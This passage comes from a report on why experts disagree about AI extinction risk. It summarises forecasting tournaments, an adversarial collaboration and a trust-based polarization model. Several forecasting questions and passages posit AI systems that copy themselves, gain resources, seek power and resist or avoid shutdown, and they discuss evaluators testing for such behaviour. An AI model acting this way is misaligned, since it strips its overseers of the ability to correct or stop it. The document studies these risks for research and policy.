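|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for every cause of extinction, but the difference was much larger for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about AI's near-term progress, so differing expectations about it do not fully explain their disagreement about extinction.

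Critics doubted that the tournament had been a fair test of persuasion. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and could not absorb them in a few months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant reported seeing nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and another said that discussion faded as the tournament went on.

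### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

Rosenberg and colleagues designed the second exchange partly to answer these criticisms. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. It ran in April and May 2023, and the institute published the results in March 2024.

The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. The eleven "concerned" participants were safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Rosenberg and colleagues expected this group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent, and began recruiting it with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because they chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between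 the groups is weak evidence of how divided experts are in general.

The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics spent longer partly because the institute had asked them to read the case for worrying about AI and arranged sessions for them with AI risk experts. Everyone could argue on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with a member of the other group. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for questions that might settle the disagreement. Moderators led about 35 of these calls.

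The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
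| Average | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The groups moved slightly closer together, mostly because six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of events outside the project. GPT-4 had just come out, and they were encouraged by how seriously governments and the public were taking the risk. One other participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

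The two sides still disagreed greatly. To move from 0.12 to 20 percent by Bayes' rule, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The strict definition of catastrophe explains only part of the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1 percent and the other side's was 32 percent.

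Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because by the end each group could describe the other's main arguments in close to the other's own terms. The sceptics argued that extinction would require many unlikely steps, that killing everyone is hard, and that theories of AI risk lack real examples. The concerned group pointed to rapid progress, the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, and commercial pressure to cut corners. The sceptics' summaries did leave out one of the concerned group's arguments, that survival would also require many things to go right.

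Relations between the groups were fairly good. Seven sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some people on both sides still felt their opponents had misunderstood them or had the facts wrong.

Researchers show similar stubbornness in disputes outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what researchers in other adversarial collaborations said when asked whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34 percent reported a change, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed account of the AI project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

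### What would change their minds?

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers might change people's estimates of the risk. They turned the most promising ones into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Participants estimated how likely the event in each question was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated what each person's estimate of catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

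A good crux must be reasonably likely to happen and matter if it does. The table gives the median answers for some of the strongest cruxes and for a surprisingly weak one in the last row.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |
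| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 19% |
| Superforecasters become over 90% confident that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 40% | 25% / 25% |
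| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 25% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would become ten times as worried if superforecasters did, but would not respond if alignment researchers, who study how to give AI the right goals, became much less worried. The concerned group would respond most to the alignment researchers and somewhat to the superforecasters. This could reflect trust based on agreement, but people may also expect their peers to change their minds only for good reasons.

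The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would worry them. If evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1 percent. That would still be far below the concerned group's estimate.

Rosenberg and colleagues also compared individual sceptics with individual concerned participants. For the question about copying and shutdown, they ranked these pairs by how much the answer would narrow their disagreement and took the median pair, who were 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the answer would reduce this gap by about 1.2 points, or 5 percent, to 21.48 on average. None of the other questions they tested was expected to narrow the groups' disagreement more. The 22.7-point gap describes only this pair, whereas the groups' averages were 27.9 points apart at the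 start and 23.3 at the end, and their medians were 24.9 and 19.9 points apart.

The small effect partly follows from the sceptics' confidence. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't consistently see more than a 10 percent chance of raising it above 1 percent, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed their current one. There may also be better questions, and events before 2030 may reveal little about the rest of the century.

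### Agreement about the longer term

The groups were much closer on some larger questions. The median sceptic saw a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant saw an 88 percent chance. The sceptics also gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome within a thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being.

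The two groups differed most about timing. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic answered 2450 and the median concerned participant 2045. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the extinction of large animals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Several sceptics still considered the danger serious, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

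The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that sceptics spent more time on each question and met deadlines more often than the other group. The project team thought personality might contribute to the disagreement, but did not test this.

### Have the sides moved since?

The tournament's first results show that AI has advanced faster than both groups expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions on various subjects whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International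 Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while the superforecasters had predicted that AI would first win a gold medal there in 2035 and the experts had predicted 2030.

This doesn't clearly favour the people who worry more about AI, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The answers also don't show whether anyone has revised their estimate of the risk of extinction. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux, so faster progress alone might not bring the sides together.

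Later work shows that experts are still divided, but it does not show whether individuals have changed their minds. Field's survey found the division in 2025, and the podcast arguments that Koçak and colleagues analysed run to March 2026.

Most of the cruxes from the adversarial collaboration will resolve in 2030, when it will be clearer which group predicted AI's development better. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust that group's forecasts for 2100.

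## Does agreement-weighted trust explain the division over AI risk?

Nobody appears to have published work applying O'Connor and Weatherall's model, or the models that grew out of it, to the dispute over AI risk, and nobody has tested the application here with simulations or experiments. This section applies the model to the disagreement over how likely a catastrophe is, not to the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics, because the model deals with questions of fact and that quarrel is partly about values.

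### Matching the model to the dispute

In the model, B is better than A, so everyone who ends up doubting B is wrong. Treating sceptics about AI risk as the doubters would therefore assume that they are mistaken. It is fairer to set up the model twice, once assuming the risk is high and once assuming it is negligible.

| Part of the model | If the risk is high | If the risk is negligible |
|---|---|---|
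| True hypothesis | Advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe | Ordinary safeguards will keep advanced AI under control |
| A trial | Testing an AI system for dangerous behaviour, such as resisting shutdown | Building a more capable system and seeing whether its safeguards hold |
| Who runs trials | Safety researchers and evaluators | Developers who expect the safeguards to work |
| Who hears the results second-hand | Sceptics | Concerned researchers |
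| What people share | Test results | Records of safe use |
| Distance between two people | The difference between their probabilities of catastrophe | The same |

If the risk is high, a sceptic is in Lena's position. She doesn't look for dangerous behaviour because she expects to find nothing important, so she hears about it from people whose judgment she already doubts. A concerned researcher is in that position if the risk is negligible, because she would rather not build more capable systems and so learns how well safeguards work mainly from developers who were confident in them all along.

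The model's rule for who runs trials does not fit the dispute over AI risk well. Its agents try B only if they think B is probably better. In Rosenberg and colleagues' adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant ended with a 20 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the model's rule, this person would not test for danger and would join the developers, because they think a catastrophe will probably not happen. But people look for dangers they consider unlikely because missing one could do so much harm, so a model of the dispute would need a threshold for testing that depends on the stakes.

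### What fits

People who doubt a danger do seem to know less about the research on it. In Field's survey, the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with the vocabulary of AI safety. There was a weaker pattern in the other direction, with the most concerned respondents slightly less familiar with practical machine learning concepts, and those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent less likely to work in engineering. Each camp may therefore depend on the other for some of its evidence, as both versions of the model require. But people can know a term without running any tests, and ordinary specialization would produce the same pattern.

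Opinions on different questions about AI are also correlated, as the factionalization model predicts. Respondents who wanted AI that outperforms the best human scientists "soon" gave an average of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Those who never wanted such AI gave it 1.8. This correlation could arise without any distrust, though, because someone who thinks we can turn off dangerous systems has good reason to be less afraid of building them.

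Opinions that tend to go together despite being unrelated would be better evidence. The closest candidate in Field's survey is the statement that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that we should care about. Safety researchers gave it 4.29 on average and academics 3.29. Whether an AI is dangerous is a separate question from whether it has welfare, but a person who expects AIs to develop their own drives may find both more plausible. The safety average also seems to come from only seven people.

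Some people on each side have discounted the other side because of who is on it. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote that the concerned group "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". On the other side, Peter McCluskey, who thought in 2022 that people were underestimating AI, took part in the earlier forecasting tournament. He wrote afterwards that its experts were probably "more accurate than random guesses. But maybe not by a large margin".

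Neither behaves quite like Lena. The sceptic dismissed theories and McCluskey dismissed forecasts, whereas Lena refuses to believe an experimental result. McCluskey had also noticed nobody among the experts with substantial expertise in machine learning, which was a reason that did not depend on their opinions.

The questions about whose change of mind would matter give broader evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that both groups trust authorities similar to themselves much more than authorities similar to the other group. They think the most likely reason is that people expect those whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only in response to surprising new information. This trust is still based on agreement, but it is fairly sensible.

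The website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues superintelligent AI would kill everyone, notes that well-known scientists disagree and advises readers to assess both sides' arguments for themselves rather than judge by source. It adds that explanations of why experts disagree "should be treated as an afterthought".

### What does not fit

Ian can treat ten patients with B every round and count how many recover. Nobody can count AI catastrophes this way, because the first one might be the last, and years without one provide little evidence. Suppose one person thinks there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe over the next 75 years, spread evenly, and another thinks there is no chance. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of 0.97 on the first view and 1 on the second, so they reduce the odds of the first view by only 3 percent.

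Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as whether today's systems show behaviour that could become dangerous in more capable ones. The bandit model assumes that people agree on what a result would imply, as Ian and Lena do about seven recoveries in ten. That assumption fails for indirect evidence, because two AI researchers may accept the same test result and disagree about whether it has anything to do with extinction.

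The evidence about AI risk is also selective, whereas agents in the model report every trial and their results reflect B's true success rate. People who test AI systems choose which behaviours to look for, which situations to create and which results to publish, and developers may prefer to publicize cases where their safeguards worked.

One forecasting question in the adversarial collaboration was whether, by 2030, there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of instrumental convergence in AI models. Instrumental convergence was a central idea in the case for concern, yet the answer would not have changed the median participant's estimate in either group. One concerned participant said such behaviour was "not very difficult to demonstrate". If researchers could produce four examples whether or not AI will cause a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A sceptic can then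 give the examples little weight without doubting anyone's honesty.

Finally, all agents in the model want the same thing and mean the same thing by "better". Roytburg and Miller find, however, that AI safety researchers treat "alignment" as a problem of control, while AI ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. A system that reliably does what its owner wants could be aligned in the first sense but not the second.

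Differences in values and definitions matter less in the dispute over extinction. Koçak and colleagues traced only about 15 percent of the disagreements over existential risk to values or definitions, while values alone accounted for a third of those over AI companions and human relationships. The low figure is not simply a result of people leaving their values unstated, because the method also infers unstated premises, including more than 40 percent of the premises about values.

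### How far apart are 0.1 percent and 20 percent?

The trust rule depends on the distance between two people's beliefs, which O'Connor and Weatherall measure by subtracting one credence from the other. By this measure, most participants in the adversarial collaboration look fairly close together. The table shows how large the mistrust multiplier, m, would have to be for two people to stop influencing each other.

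| Who | Gap in percentage points | m at which trust runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Medians of the two groups after eight weeks | 19.9 | 5.0 |
| Median pair on the question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown | 22.7 | 4.4 |
| Most and least worried participants after eight weeks | 55 | 1.8 |
| Yampolskiy and LeCun | More than 98 | About 1.02 |

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated values of m only up to 3. At every value in that range, the median pair would influence each other. With m set to 2, a sceptic would still give a typical concerned researcher's reports a weight of about 0.6. Only people near the extremes would ignore each other.

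The dispute also doesn't meet O'Connor and Weatherall's definition of stable polarization, which requires one camp to have a credence above 0.99 in a hypothesis and the rest to have a credence of 0.5 or below. No participant put the risk of catastrophe above 65 percent, so neither camp is above 0.99 on the hypothesis that a catastrophe will happen. If the hypothesis is that no catastrophe will happen, the median sceptic is above 0.99, but the median concerned participant also thinks it is probably true, with a credence of 0.80.

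But a gap that is small today could grow. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1 percent and a concerned researcher at 20 percent, with m at 2. The researcher makes a discovery that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Her credence rises to 71 percent, while the sceptic, who discounts her report, moves only to 0.64 percent. They are now 71 points apart, so the sceptic ignores everything she reports afterwards.

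Now suppose the sceptic makes the discoveries, and each is ten times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. The concerned researcher's estimate of the risk falls from 20 percent to 9.4, then 2.6, then 0.4. She never stops listening to the sceptic, because both their estimates are moving towards zero and the distance between them keeps shrinking.

So when distance is measured in percentage points, the model predicts a lasting split if AI is dangerous and agreement if it is safe. This happens because both camps start near the bottom of the scale, where evidence of danger can move them much further apart than evidence of safety can. The result is not evidence of how open-minded either camp is.

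The two camps are further apart when their forecasts are compared by odds. Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic scale to judge their forecasting questions because they thought a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent was often more significant than one from 15 to 18 percent. The odds of catastrophe at 20 percent are 250 times the odds at 0.1 percent. That gap is as large as the one between someone who gives a claim a 50 percent chance of being true and someone who gives it 99.6 percent.

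To use this measure in the trust rule, one can replace d × m with the logarithm of the ratio between two people's odds, divided by the logarithm of the ratio at which trust reaches zero. That limit has no obvious value, so the table repeats the two examples with limits of a thousand and a million. Every report again favours the true answer by a factor of ten, and the person who reports it trusts it completely.

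| Measure of distance | Sceptic hears evidence of danger | Concerned researcher hears evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points, m = 2 | Stops listening at 0.64% | Falls to 0.4% after three reports and keeps listening |
| Odds, trust runs out at a ratio of 1,000 | Stops listening at 0.32% | Stops listening at 16.5% |
| Odds, trust runs out at a ratio of 1,000,000 | Passes 50% after five reports | Stops listening at 2.5% |

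With a limit of a thousand, the split lasts whichever side is right. With a limit of a million, the sceptic comes to accept that a catastrophe is likely if the concerned researcher is right, and the concerned researcher gives up most of her concern if the sceptic is right. We therefore can't use the model to predict whether the division over AI risk will last unless we know how experts judge the distance between their opinions.

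People who disagree about AI risk may not think in single probabilities. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the main uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance rather than randomness, so a probability is not always the best way to express it. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and no single number can express both what is known and what is unknown.

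Some participants in the adversarial collaboration had similar doubts about their own figures. A concerned participant called one forecast a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and a sceptic considered such long-term forecasts very unreliable. Two people who answer 0.1 and 20 percent might give overlapping ranges if asked, which would make it unclear how much they disagree.

### Distrust, different priors or different readings?

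After eight weeks of paid discussion, the two groups' medians were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. Distrust could explain why they moved so little, but so could different priors, the credences people held before seeing the evidence. People who trust each other and agree on what the evidence implies will multiply their odds by the same number. If their odds start 250-fold apart, they stay that far apart, and their probabilities become nearly equal only when the evidence is strong enough to push them all close to 0 or all close to 1. A discussion that produces few new facts about AI would barely change their estimates.

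The forecasts can be used to roughly separate the groups' priors from their readings of the evidence. One can calculate from each group's median answers how much a future event would multiply that group's estimated odds of catastrophe. If the groups differed only in their priors, the two numbers in each row of the table would be the same.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' odds multiplied by | Concerned group's odds multiplied by |
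|---|---|---|
| Developers try to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 9 | 1.1 |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.0 | 0.07 |

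These numbers are approximate because they combine medians that may come from different people, and because many of the forecasts took only ten minutes, but the differences between the rows are large. The two groups would respond equally to developers disabling a power-seeking AI, so they seem to differ only in their priors on that question.

The median sceptic would treat the evaluators' finding as strong evidence of danger, while the median concerned participant thought it almost as likely without a catastrophe as with one.

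This row is also evidence against strong distrust. The question was about what METR, an organization that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, or a similar project would conclude. So the sceptics said they would respond to a report from people who study the dangers they doubt. If they distrusted such people the way Lena distrusts Ian, they would have said the report would not affect them. They might behave differently when a real report arrived.

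Distrust could explain the last two rows, in which the sceptics would ignore alignment researchers and experts chosen by their opponents. But the sceptics' estimates could also stay the same if they trusted the experts completely. Many sceptics doubted that AI would seek power, or thought that killing everyone would be too difficult, so solving alignment would remove a danger that they had hardly counted.

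People may also imagine different events when they answer the same question, a point Rosenberg and colleagues credit to Alex Lawsen. When asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person may picture one that defies powerful governments, while a sceptic may picture something harmless that only technically counts. If so, part of the apparent difference in how they interpret the evidence would disappear once an event had happened and everyone could see what it was.

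Selective contact cannot explain why the exchange failed, because everyone could read the same forum and talk to the other side. It may explain why the groups started so far apart. McCluskey wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI risk, that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent AI progress was hype. In Roytburg and Miller's co-author network, few people connect the fields of safety and ethics. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raises the share of ties within one field from 83.1 to 90.7 percent.

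In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers from other fields who had not changed their minds cited the strong evidence for their original hypothesis. Some who gave a more complicated answer said the work had shown when each side's theory holds. These answers suggest differences over evidence more than distrust of opponents, though people may be unaware of their distrust or reluctant to admit it.

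Koçak and colleagues' results also favour the explanation that people start from different priors and read the evidence differently, since speakers disagreed mostly about forecasts and about causes and effects. However, the study compared what people say about AI and did not separately measure how much they trust each other.

On balance, different priors and different readings explain the failed exchange better than distrust does. The groups understood each other's arguments, most participants were satisfied with the other side, and the sceptics expected to respond to a worrying test result. Distrust may still have contributed, particularly outside the project, where people aren't paid to listen and no moderator steps in when discussions turn combative, as a few did even within the project. The project had only 22 participants, whom the organizers chose partly for being collaborative, so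 it can't show how much experts in general discount each other's evidence.

### A study that could decide

An experiment could measure agreement-weighted trust directly by showing people the same AI test results with and without their authors' names. Researchers would recruit sceptics and concerned experts, record each person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe from AI, and give everyone short reports of real but unfamiliar tests. Half of the reports would describe dangerous behaviour, and half would describe a search that found none. The researchers would randomly present each report with no author or with an author whose own estimate was 0.1, 20 or 60 percent.

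Participants would then estimate how likely the result is to be genuine, how likely such a result would be if a catastrophe were coming and if one were not, and how likely they now think a catastrophe is. The explanations predict different estimates.

| Explanation | Is the result genuine? | What does it imply? | Effect of hiding the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement-weighted trust | Doubt grows with the distance between author's and reader's opinions | The camps agree | The camps respond more alike |
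| Different readings | The camps agree | The camps disagree | None |
| Different priors | The camps agree | The camps agree, and multiply their odds by the same number | None |
| Bias towards welcome results | Doubt depends on what the result supports | The camps may agree | None |

Reports that go against their author's opinion would be especially useful for testing the trust rule. Suppose a concerned researcher looks for dangerous behaviour and finds none. Under the trust rule, a sceptic would discount this report as much as an alarming one from the same person. A sceptic who is biased towards welcome results would accept it readily. A sceptic who suspects concerned researchers of exaggerating might trust it more than a similar report from a fellow sceptic, because the author had no motive to invent it.

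The authors' stated probabilities would also help to show how experts measure the distance between their own view and an author's. For a sceptic at 0.1 percent, an author at 60 percent is three times as far away as an author at 20 percent in percentage points, but only about a third further away in log odds. If sceptics trusted the two authors almost equally, the simulations that measure distance by subtracting credences would be a poor guide to this dispute.

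The experimenters would have to keep the authors' qualifications the same, so that readers could not use opinion as a clue to competence. They would also have to control who passes on the report. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* cites a study in which people's trust in a Facebook article depended much more on who had shared it than on where it was first published. The experimenters could ask real researchers from both camps to check each result and vouch for it, then vary whose name the reader sees, instead of inventing authors.

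Such a study would need more people than the adversarial collaboration had. If each person rated a single report, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two conditions would take about 64 people in each. Recruiting that many researchers would be hard, since only about one in ten of those Field contacted replied. The study could need fewer people if each one rated several reports.

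A single session could show that experts discount evidence from people who disagree with them, but not that this keeps them divided. To test whether it does, the experimenters would need to run several rounds and show participants each other's revised estimates between rounds. If participants base their trust on agreement, those whose estimates move apart in one round should give each other's evidence less weight in the next.

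## What could end a stable split?

Lena remains sceptical of treatment B because she ignores Ian's reports and only people who favour B, like Ian, test it. The split can end only if Ian regains influence on her or she gets evidence from another source. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below set the mistrust multiplier, m, at 2, so two people stop influencing each other once their credences are 0.5 apart. Each of Ian's reports again describes seven recoveries in ten patients.

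### A neutral party

O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that the US National Science Foundation could bring together independent researchers to review the evidence on Lyme disease. Doctors who distrust the other camp might still listen to reviewers whose beliefs are closer to their own.

Suppose Ian has reached a credence of 0.99 that B is better, while Lena is stuck at 0.27. A reviewer at 0.55 is close enough to Ian to give his reports some weight, and close enough to Lena to influence her. The reviewer gives Ian's next report a weight of 0.12, and her credence rises to 0.59. If she passes the report on and Lena judges it by the reviewer's opinion instead of Ian's, Lena gives it a weight of 0.37 and her credence rises to 0.41. A second report raises it to 0.61, and Lena starts trying B herself.

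The reviewer has to publish early, though, because each report she reads makes her more confident in B. If she reads four reports before publishing anything, her credence rises to 0.80. Lena ignores anyone above 0.77, so the finished review doesn't affect Lena's view.

The example also depends on Lena giving Ian's report three times as much weight as the reviewer did. If she allowed for the reviewer's doubts by multiplying the two weights, her credence would rise only to 0.29. A neutral party therefore helps most by checking the data, such as Ian's patient records, so that nobody has to rely on his judgment.

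Passing results on is not enough to end a split if people still judge them by who produced them. Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers (2025), in *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake*, added 20 citizens to a version of the model with 20 scientists. A rapporteur told the citizens about every result, but they trusted each scientist according to how closely their opinions matched. When citizens gave no trust to scientists whose opinions were at least 0.5 away from their own, only slightly more than half of them came to accept the better theory, even in the best of four common networks.

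With stronger distrust, one reviewer can't connect the camps. If m is 3, people influence each other only when they are less than a third apart. Ian and Lena are 0.72 apart, so they would need at least two reviewers between them, for example at 0.50 and 0.75.

In the Lyme dispute, the National Academies' 2025 review was close to what O'Connor and Weatherall proposed, but the dispute has continued.

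The nearest counterpart in AI is the International AI Safety Report, which experts from many countries write under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. How the two camps measure distance may affect whether both can see such a panel as neutral. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' final median probability of catastrophe was 0.12 percent and the concerned group's was 20 percent. A panel that estimated 10 percent would be about halfway between them in percentage points. But its odds of catastrophe would be about 92 times the sceptics' and less than half the concerned group's, so sceptics might see it as part of the other camp. Measured by odds, the midpoint is about 1.7 percent. Bengio also warns publicly about catastrophic risks, which could lead sceptics to discount the report even if its other authors hold a range of opinions.

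Outside evaluators with access inside AI companies could play a similar role. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration expected to respond to a worrying finding from such evaluators, so they don't seem to see the evaluators as opponents. But evaluators who repeatedly report danger could lose the sceptics' trust, just as the reviewer lost Lena's. Concerned researchers might also distrust evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access.

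### Hiding who produced the evidence

Lena can't apply the trust rule to a report if she doesn't know whose it is. If she saw Ian's results without his name and took them at face value, she would in effect be treating the distance between them as zero. A single report would then move her from 0.27 to 0.65.

But the subject of a report can reveal its author's camp. In the model, only people who favour B test it, so Lena can work out that any report about B comes from someone with a credence of at least 0.5. A sceptic about AI risk can similarly guess that an anonymous report of an AI resisting shutdown comes from a safety researcher. Machine learning conferences often hide authors' names from reviewers, but readers see the names once the paper is published.

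Ian could also keep his name on his reports but hide his opinion. If Lena had still thought he was at 0.6, where he started, his first three reports would have moved her from 0.20 to 0.27, then 0.40, then 0.63.

Bristow and colleagues mention people in AI safety who encourage others to stop talking about "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Critics consider such numbers subjective and unscientific. If people trust those who agree with them, stating a number also gives opponents a reason to discount the speaker's evidence.

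Group labels may matter as well as individual opinions. Stein and colleagues cite research in which people had less influence on members of another group when group identity was noticeable. In one version of their model, noticeable identities made agents more likely to reject evidence from outsiders, with effects similar to those of homophily.

### Stronger evidence

Better data from Ian can't change Lena's opinion once she gives his reports no weight. It can help while she still gives them some, but the number of people reporting also matters. When she started at 0.2 and Ian at 0.6, a conclusive result from him would have raised her only to 0.36. If three colleagues at 0.6 had each reported a conclusive result in the same round, she would have reached 0.59. Several replications by people with moderate opinions can therefore move her further than one perfect study.

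Running a trial herself could also change Lena's mind, because she trusts her own results completely. Her credence is 0.27, so she would not choose to test B, but a funder could pay her to do it. If B cures 60 percent of patients, there is a 38 percent chance that treating ten patients would raise her credence above 0.5, and an 84 percent chance that treating fifty would.

In the AI dispute, this would mean asking sceptics to test systems for dangerous behaviour and concerned researchers to test whether safeguards hold. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) suggests a similar exercise, in which AI safety and AI ethics researchers would look for faults in AI systems together.

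Bristow and colleagues recommend testing contested claims wherever possible, such as the claims that current AI systems increase the risk of bioterrorism and that AI safety and AI ethics compete for money and attention. Researchers can test such claims more easily than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, though the results may not change anyone's estimate much.

### Agreeing beforehand what a result would mean

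Discussing how to interpret the data would help Wilma, Luke and Heidi, who split because they saw twenty data points before discussing how common 1s would be if their hypothesis was true. It would not help Ian and Lena, who already agree on what seven recoveries in ten would imply.

If they had talked first, while their credences were still equal, they would have settled on the correct figure. After that, even a very large experiment would have moved them in the same direction.

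Two groups that published widely read essays on AI in April 2025 have tried to find tests whose meaning they could agree on in advance. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how AI could transform the world within a few years by automating AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will arrive gradually, as those of electricity and the internet did.

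At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*). For example, both groups expected AI systems to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. This agreement makes the larger dispute harder to settle, because events that both sides expect have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

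The two groups agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, Narayanan and Kapoor's view will have failed or stopped being useful. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. But Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people may not know whether AGI exists even after someone has built it. The two groups could then disagree about whether strong AGI had been developed.

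People can also disagree about how to score a forecast if they haven't settled this beforehand. *AI 2027* is an example. Its forecasters later reported that events were moving at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted. The blog Second Thoughts objects that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI would speed up its own development. By the forecasters' own estimate, that effect was only 17 percent of what they had predicted.

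Some results would not bear on the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect society slowly even if its abilities improve rapidly, so they don't think a new breakthrough should make anyone doubt their view. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, calls its biggest disagreement with them "paradigmatic". It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and then to overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

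A useful test would therefore have to measure whether obstacles outside the laboratory slow AI's effects. In late 2025, the two groups were working together on metrics that could show early which future was arriving.

### Sharing less at first

Some models suggest that scientists should sometimes begin by sharing less evidence, although they usually advise each other to share more. A small experiment kept Wilma, Luke and Heidi talking. In Stein and colleagues' model, short exchanges could be safer for people who met mostly like-minded partners.

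The same remedy makes matters worse if distrust is causing the split. Suppose Ian starts at a credence of 0.6 and Lena at 0.2, and he divides his first report into four smaller ones that each multiply the odds by 1.5 and together contain as much evidence as the original. Ian becomes more confident after each report, so Lena trusts him less each time. She stops listening after two, at 0.22, whereas the single report took her to 0.27. If people distrust those who disagree with them, it is better to release a lot of evidence at once, before its producers' credences have moved too far from their audience's.

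Cutting researchers off from each other can also do harm. When trust depended on agreement in Ferrari and colleagues' simulations, isolated scientists did worst. Citizens favoured the better theory most often when scientists had a moderate number of connections. Scientists with few connections lacked information, while those with many were more exposed to misleading results. When trust didn't depend on agreement, a highly connected scientific community made citizens less likely to favour the better theory.

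These simulations may overstate the damage from distrust because Ferrari and colleagues simplified the trust rule. When a scientist's opinion is too far from an agent's own, the agent becomes certain that the scientist's report is false instead of ignoring it. This rule resembles the anti-updating version of O'Connor and Weatherall's model.

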